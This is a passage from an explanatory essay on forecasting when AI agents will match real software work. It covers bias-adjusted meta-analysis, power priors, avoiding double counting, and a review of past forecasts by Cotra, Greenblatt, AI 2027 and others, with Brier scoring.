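so a study that may be badly biased gets less weight, and one with a known tendency to exaggerate is also shifted in the right direction. A simple quality score can't make that shift. Turner and colleagues applied the method to eight studies of an injection that prevents some pregnant women from producing antibodies dangerous to later babies. The estimated benefit changed by about 10%, but the variance of the combined estimate almost tripled. The largest study suffered most, because its apparent precision had been hiding uncertainty about bias.

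The same steps work for the transfer gap. Suppose a company records every task its agents attempt for a month and finds a 6-hour horizon when the benchmark horizon is 12 hours. This implies a gap of 2, with a standard error from chance of about 20%. But the staff kept some awkward tasks for themselves, and the assessors think this internal bias made the agents' horizon look 1.5 times too long, with a range of 1 to 2.25. The company's code is also newer and tidier than the code in the target question. The assessors estimate this external bias as a factor of 1.3, with a range of 1 to 1.7. The adjusted gap is 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 11.

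The baseline gap was 3, with a range of about 1 to 10. Combining it with the company's raw figure lowers the estimate to 2.1 and moves the forecast date about 69 days earlier. Combining it with the adjusted figure raises the estimate to 3.5 and moves the date 28 days later. The same record can therefore move the forecast in either direction, depending on how much bias the forecaster expects.

Good estimates of bias usually come from other studies. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes meta-analyses that corrected observational results because separate work on self-reports had found that the median study overstated the treatment effect by 30%. METR's first trial offers a comparable correction for programmers' estimates of their own speed. Turner and colleagues' method leaves out selective publication, which they say analysts should deal with first, so it suits company logs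 and recruited programmers much better than ordinary forum posts.

A power prior is a simpler way to use a large but doubtful dataset. The analyst raises the likelihood of the older or outside data to a power between 0 and 1, as *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains. A power of 0 ignores those data and a power of 1 gives them full weight. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the power as the fraction of each outside patient that the analysis counts, and notes that the method has been criticized mainly because that fraction is hard to choose.

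Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best choice. To estimate a single success rate from N outside cases, it is

power = 1 / (2 × N × D + 1)

where D measures the mismatch between the outside data and the data of interest. If the success rate is q in the outside data and p in the target population, then

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

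Suppose recruited programmers succeed in 50 of 100 attempts, while 136 of 200 forum posts (68%) report success. The mismatch D is 0.066 and the best power is 0.036, so the 200 posts count as about 7 attempts. The combined success rate is 51%, whereas pooling everything at full weight would give 62%. Even 10,000 posts at the same success rate would count as only 7.5 attempts, because the posts can never count as more than 1/(2D) attempts. If 55% of posts had reported success, that limit would be about 100 attempts.

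The forecaster needs the recruits' results to estimate the mismatch, but a rough figure is enough. Reznik shows that doubling the best power reduces accuracy only slightly, while using a large, badly mismatched dataset at full weight is far worse than ignoring it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, in common cases, estimating the power from the data never gives the outside data full weight, even when they agree perfectly with the new data. If the forecaster has measured how much more likely people are to post successes than failures, it is better to correct the posted odds first and then discount for any remaining mismatch.

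*Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* derives similar limits on how much information trials at high risk of bias can provide. Collecting more posts from the same forum soon stops helping, whether the problem is correlation, bias or mismatch.

### One release, counted twice

A new model usually brings higher benchmark scores and many posts from practitioners at about the same time. If the forecaster has already raised the baseline because of the scores, the posts may add almost no new information.

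The likelihood ratio for programmers' posts has to be calculated given the benchmark score. Suppose a large jump in scores is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, and a wave of praise, considered alone, is 1.6 times as likely. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios would raise a 40% probability to 68%. But after a large jump in scores, programmers would probably be enthusiastic whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the chance of praise after such a jump is 90% when the hypothesis is true and 85% when it is false, the ratio for praise is only 1.06 and the correct probability is 59%.

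By the same logic, disappointment after a high score is more informative than praise. With those figures, if scores jump but no wave of praise follows, the probability is 47%, below the 57% that the score alone would justify. Programmers may have found a weakness that the benchmark missed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the C compiler, and the baseline already starts from that model's 12-hour horizon. A forecaster who also moves the date earlier because of the compiler counts the same model's ability twice. The compiler should change the forecast only if it shows more or less ability than people would expect from a model with that horizon.

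A trend that doubles every 131 days already predicts regular record scores, so a new record that falls on the trend line shouldn't change the forecast. It is also a mistake to count one report twice, by using it first to shrink the transfer gap and then to raise the resulting probability.

### Which source should lead

One common approach is to rely mainly on benchmarks and use reports to explain the scores, for example by showing what sort of mistake an agent makes. On this view, reports shouldn't change the forecast much. The baseline came from benchmarks because every model is tested on the same tasks and the failures stay in the record.

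binpord (2026), a developer who blogs about choosing AI coding tools, accepts part of this argument. For the coding ability of the model itself, binpord considers a standard benchmark with a minimal harness the best measure available. But for choosing a tool, binpord recommends using scores only to draw up a shortlist and then deciding from experience, because models with similar scores can differ in speed and in how much supervision they need. The benchmark in question was SWE-bench Verified, shortly before OpenAI's audit found many of its tests faulty, so binpord's confidence in it now looks too high.

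The same post gives reasons why benchmarks can understate ability. Benchmark designers favour hard tasks because a test that every model passes is useless, whereas an ordinary week of work includes plenty of easy ones. An agent that sensibly asks what an unclear instruction means will also fail, because nobody is there to answer. For some kinds of work, the transfer gap could be less than 1, although forecasters who put benchmarks first tend to think of it as a penalty.

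One argument for treating practitioner reports as the earlier signal is that programmers try a new model on real work the day it comes out, while a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to test. In 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. But users also raise many false alarms, and the correct ones are much easier to pick out afterwards. An early signal is also less useful when the forecast date is further away. Hearing about an ability three weeks before a benchmark confirms it could decide a question that closes next month, but it hardly matters for a forecast whose plausible dates span two years.

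METR thinks each source of evidence has its own weaknesses. Benchmarks are standardised and easy to repeat, but they probably overstate what AI does in real use and may cover a narrow range of tasks that are cheap to grade. Randomised trials are carefully controlled but very expensive, and their results can be hard to convert into the quantity a forecaster wants. Data from wide deployment are plentiful and cover many kinds of work, but they are subject to selection effects. Surveys are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies, but respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions.

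This view fits the evidence best. Maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed a benchmark's tests, and a trial contradicted developers' beliefs about their own speed. Knowing that every source can mislead doesn't settle how much weight each one should get, but a forecaster can sensibly take the slope mainly from benchmarks, which have the longest consistent series, and use reports and company records to adjust the transfer gap.

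When sources disagree, the forecaster should also check their dates. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Some of the difference may therefore reflect real progress, in which case a forecaster who attributed all of it to exaggeration would discount the surveys too much.

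### When to give reports more weight, and when less

Reports deserve more weight when a benchmark is near its ceiling, because the benchmark's estimate of the horizon is less precise there. If the benchmark horizon were known exactly, the company's adjusted record from the earlier example would get 57% of the weight in an estimate of the horizon in ordinary work. With METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, the same record would get 74%.

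Reports also matter more for work that benchmarks leave out, such as maintaining a product for months or finding out what a customer wants. For forecasting whether AI can do a job, even a flawed report may be a better guide than a trend from different kinds of tasks.

A surprising result that others can inspect is stronger evidence than several expected ones. Its likelihood ratio is high because few people would have predicted it if the hypothesis were false, and inspection reduces the chance that the claim is wrong. Andrew Kelley's concession about the Bun port also deserves extra weight because it went against his own interest, but it shouldn't count as fully separate evidence from the port itself.

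Reports deserve less weight when they concern a model whose scores are already in the baseline, when the author doesn't disclose failed attempts, or when the only result is that the author felt faster. They should count for almost nothing if the question resolves on a benchmark score, because the forecaster then has no transfer gap to estimate, and a programmer's opinion matters only if it helps predict the score.

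For four of the reports discussed earlier, the percentages below are rough judgements of how likely a forecaster was to see the report in 2026 if AI will meet the issue version by the end of 2027, and how likely if it won't.

| Report | Chance if it will | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser announcement, with no working version identified | 80% | 75% | 1.07 |
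| The Bun port, with its full test suite and a public release | 45% | 25% | 1.80 |
| Twiss's ten failed trials with GPT-5 | 70% | 80% | 0.88 |
| The compiler agents' failure to fit code into 32 kilobytes | 50% | 65% | 0.77 |

If we treat the four reports as independent, together they multiply the odds by about 1.3, which raises a 40% probability to 46%. Most of the upward movement comes from the Bun port. A reader who gave the port a higher likelihood ratio of 5 would arrive at about 70%, but would have to explain why a machine-checked translation would be so unlikely if agents still couldn't satisfy maintainers on ordinary issues.

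## Compare with past forecasts and score your own

Several forecasters have published their reasons along with their numbers, so we can see how they weighed benchmarks against practitioner reports. In some cases we can also see how accurate their forecasts were.

### Cotra's time horizon forecast

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR came third out of 421 people in a survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025. In mid-January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. At the average pace since 2019, the record would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

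Weeks later, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also cited demonstrations such as the C compiler and the browser, which went better than most people had expected.

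She doesn't say how much the benchmark and the demonstrations each changed her forecast, but the benchmark alone could explain most of the change. A horizon of 12 hours in mid-February that doubles every 131 days reaches 65 hours by the end of the year, which is 70% of the way from 24 to 100 hours, measured in doublings. With an 89-day doubling time, it reaches about 145 hours, so the benchmark could explain the whole change without the demonstrations.

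Her January range also looks too narrow. If it was roughly lognormal, it implied less than a 1% chance of a horizon of 100 hours or more, which she considered likely by early March.

Cotra also made an argument that came from neither source. Very long projects usually break down into shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, horizons could grow faster than any past doubling time suggests.

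Her 100-hour figure is hard to check. METR's older tasks couldn't measure horizons that long, as she had warned, and its newer ones rely on estimates of how long humans would take. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten other forecasts with five months of the year left. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but then found the result more ambiguous.

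### Greenblatt's estimates by type of task

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a similar change in the spring of 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (perhaps 26%, according to a footnote). In odds, this implies a combined likelihood ratio of between 2 and 2.3 for everything he had learned. A reader who gives a single impressive demonstration a ratio of 5 is making a much bigger update than Greenblatt made on all his evidence.

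He gives four main reasons. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, on benchmarks and elsewhere. He had seen agents, sometimes in his own trials, complete software projects that would take people months or years. He expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had also come to think better harnesses would get a lot more out of existing models on very large tasks.

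The most useful part of his post for other forecasters is its comparison of task types. The last column applies his ratios to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

| Type of task | 50% horizon compared with METR's tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas | About 20 times longer | 240 hours |
| METR's task suite | The same | 12 hours |
| Randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 hours |

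Greenblatt had expected a factor of only about 4 for the easy-to-verify tasks, and he now considers well over 100 plausible. He attributes this to an agent's ability to write its own tests and keep improving its program against them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Even so, he thinks the horizon at 90% success is far shorter, more like hours or days.

On these figures, the horizon for projects that make good demonstrations is 40 to 60 times the horizon for ordinary work at an AI company. That gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every 131 days. Someone who treats the C compiler as typical of ordinary work could therefore set their forecast for ordinary work about two years too early.

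Greenblatt's own trials show the same contrast, with the same person and mostly the same set-up. On two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard problem in AI research, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He doesn't name the tasks, so nobody else can check these estimates, but the mixed results make them more credible than a list of successes would be.

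He also lists evidence against short timelines. Models have poor judgement in many areas, and their judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents. He suspects that judgement depends mainly on pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text), where progress may be two to three times slower than overall progress. He has watched agents do "a lot of stupid stuff" while trying to automate research. He thinks models still fail some tasks in METR's suite because of real limits, which a better harness would only partly remove.

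His forecast for 2028 can't be scored yet. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a bigger speed-up than he had predicted for 2026, so he may still have been too cautious. But he also says his numbers are unstable, and that he had moved back towards longer timelines in the week before he published.

### A forecast from benchmarks alone

For comparison, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used no practitioner reports at all. They predicted scores for January 2026 in two steps, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer:

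rating = a × release date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

One way to forecast a benchmark score is to assume that the best models' ratings rise steadily over time, then convert the predicted rating into a score with an S-shaped curve. When Pimpale and colleagues tested this method on past data from six other benchmarks, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date.

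They made a low forecast for models in a simple harness and a high one based on the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They had data for only one forecast on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering problems. The survey in which Cotra came third included the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low / high | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
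|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security tasks) | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points off, well within the error seen in testing. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were much too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen because their method ignored the new models that spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer.

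Even the good forecast used a formula that assumes scores can approach 100%, which is unlikely given the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found. Epoch AI had doubted that flawed questions were keeping scores near 80%, but that explanation looks more likely after the audit. A programmer who had read the failed solutions might have assumed a lower maximum score and made a lower forecast.

The survey's respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure caused part of the error, but Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

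### AI 2027's benchmark and gaps

In the AI 2027 *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate how many months separate success on a benchmark from success at real work. They first extrapolated RE-Bench to a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, which they expected a model to reach in 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack before it became a superhuman coder, and estimated how long each gap would take to close at 2024's rate of progress. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch did the same.

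| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
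| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The full model sampled each gap from a wide range and accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Its median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032.

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on task length and cost, but they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. Practitioners could have helped with the sixfold disagreement about feedback. Greenblatt's later factor of 20 for tasks that agents can check themselves is 4.3 doublings, which would take about 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time Lifland and Jurkovic used. The comparison is rough, but it favours FutureSearch's 18.3 months over the other two estimates.

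AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It had expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The time horizon was either on pace (1.04x) or well behind (0.66x), depending on whether the comparison used a central run of the project's model or its originally published graph, which contained an error.

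The speed-up from AI in research was also behind the forecast, mainly because AI Futures Project had overestimated it for early 2025. A careful measurement like METR's trial, which found a slowdown, would have corrected that estimate, but AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the trial hadn't come out yet.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to 70–90% of the predicted pace. By then the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including their mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly. The two grades therefore aren't directly comparable, though there may be good reasons to drop old predictions.

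The group had also changed how it used evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added Opus 4.6 to the time horizon data and shortened the assumed doubling times. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an "automated coder" would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. With his four-month doubling time, the lower requirement brings his forecast for the automated coder forward by about six months. The change is reasonable if he was impressed by abilities that the horizon doesn't capture, but otherwise it counts Opus 4.6 twice, because the model is already in the time horizon data.

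By August, the authors preferred to extrapolate the speed uplift of programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo assumed that the uplift was 2x, that it had to reach 20x, and that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

He based the doubling time partly on staff surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The authors accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this matters little unless the exaggeration is growing. That holds only if employees overstate the gain (uplift minus one) by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, the two figures become 0.83x and 2.67x. The first is a slowdown, so there is no doubling time to calculate.

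### Amodei's 90%

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives only limited weight to AI company researchers who predict that automated research is close. The best-known insider prediction about coding shows some of the difficulties. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

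Amodei could see how his own engineers worked, which no outside forecaster could. But he didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether code that people ran once and threw away would count. In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was on many teams, but not uniformly.

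Greenblatt investigated the claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees, and estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI was writing about half of the merged code. The share was probably closer to 90% if every useful script counted. The Information reported that AI wrote only 20–25% of production code across the industry. That figure is weak evidence because it came from asking Claude, but the true industry share was very probably far below 90%.

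The claim looked better a few months later. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told followers in January 2026 that AI had written all his code for more than two months, and he put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). He was promoting his own product and didn't say how he counted. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger's look back after one year, judged the prediction wrong mainly for being too simple, though the blogger had expected to find it laughable.

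The prediction was therefore wrong about the industry and too early even for Anthropic, but right about the direction. Assuming that Amodei's statement implied a 65% chance of success within six months, Greenblatt calculates that he would have gained a little over one bit of credit from Amodei, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. The twelve-month part can't be scored because "may" is compatible with any result.

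Even if the prediction had come true on time, that would have been poor evidence about coding ability. Greenblatt guessed that engineers on a team with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive.

### What these cases can show

None of these forecasters published one forecast based on benchmarks alone and another that added practitioner reports, so we can't tell how much the reports helped. The cases also cover the same two years and a handful of companies, so one surprise, such as unexpectedly good results from training on checkable tasks, would affect nearly all of them. These forecasts are well known partly because they were bold, so they don't represent forecasts in general.

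Past forecasts weakly support taking the rate of progress from benchmarks. When forecasters used benchmark data to predict benchmark scores, most of their errors were moderate and went in both directions. They made their larger errors when predicting other things, such as revenue or the speed of research. Practitioner reports seem to have helped most by showing that ability differs between types of task, which a single trend line hides. But there are too few cases to establish that either source deserved, say, twice the weight of the other.

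### Score forecasts with and without reports

A forecaster can collect the missing comparison by keeping two sets of probabilities and scoring both. Each question needs four entries, all written before the result is known:

1. The resolution rule, including who decides, on what date, and what happens if a benchmark is withdrawn or changed.
2. The baseline probability, from benchmarks alone.
3. The likelihood ratio for each report, with closely related reports treated as one.
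4. The revised probability.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If Amodei's statement did mean 65%, it would score 0.42 on that question, while a forecast of 20% would score 0.04.

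Suppose a forecaster writes down five questions in January and resolves them in July.

| Question | Baseline | Likelihood ratio | Revised | Happened? | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model solves 20 of the forecaster's 30 private tasks | 70% | 1.8 | 81% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Maintainers accept half of an agent's 40 patches in a blind review | 40% | 1.5 | 50% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 |
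| An agent runs a small live service for a month without human repairs | 20% | 2.0 | 33% | No | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| An agent updates an old, badly tested program without breaking it | 60% | 0.5 | 43% | No | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| A colleague merges most of an agent's changes unedited for a month | 30% | 2.0 | 46% | No | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average | | | | | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The reports improved the score from 0.19 to 0.16, but this could easily be luck. If the agent had managed to update the old program, the baseline would have scored 0.15 and the revised forecasts 0.19.

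Small updates take a long time to test. Suppose reports move a forecast from 40% to 50%, and the true probability is 50%. The Brier score improves by 0.11 if the event happens and worsens by 0.09 if it doesn't, for an average improvement of 0.01. The forecaster would need about 400 independent questions for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Questions that depend on the same model release aren't independent, so the forecaster would need even more of them.

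Large updates take fewer questions to judge. If reports move the forecast from 40% to 70%, and 70% is right, about 37 questions are enough. A forecaster who resolves 20 independent questions a year could tell in about two years whether updates that large were justified.
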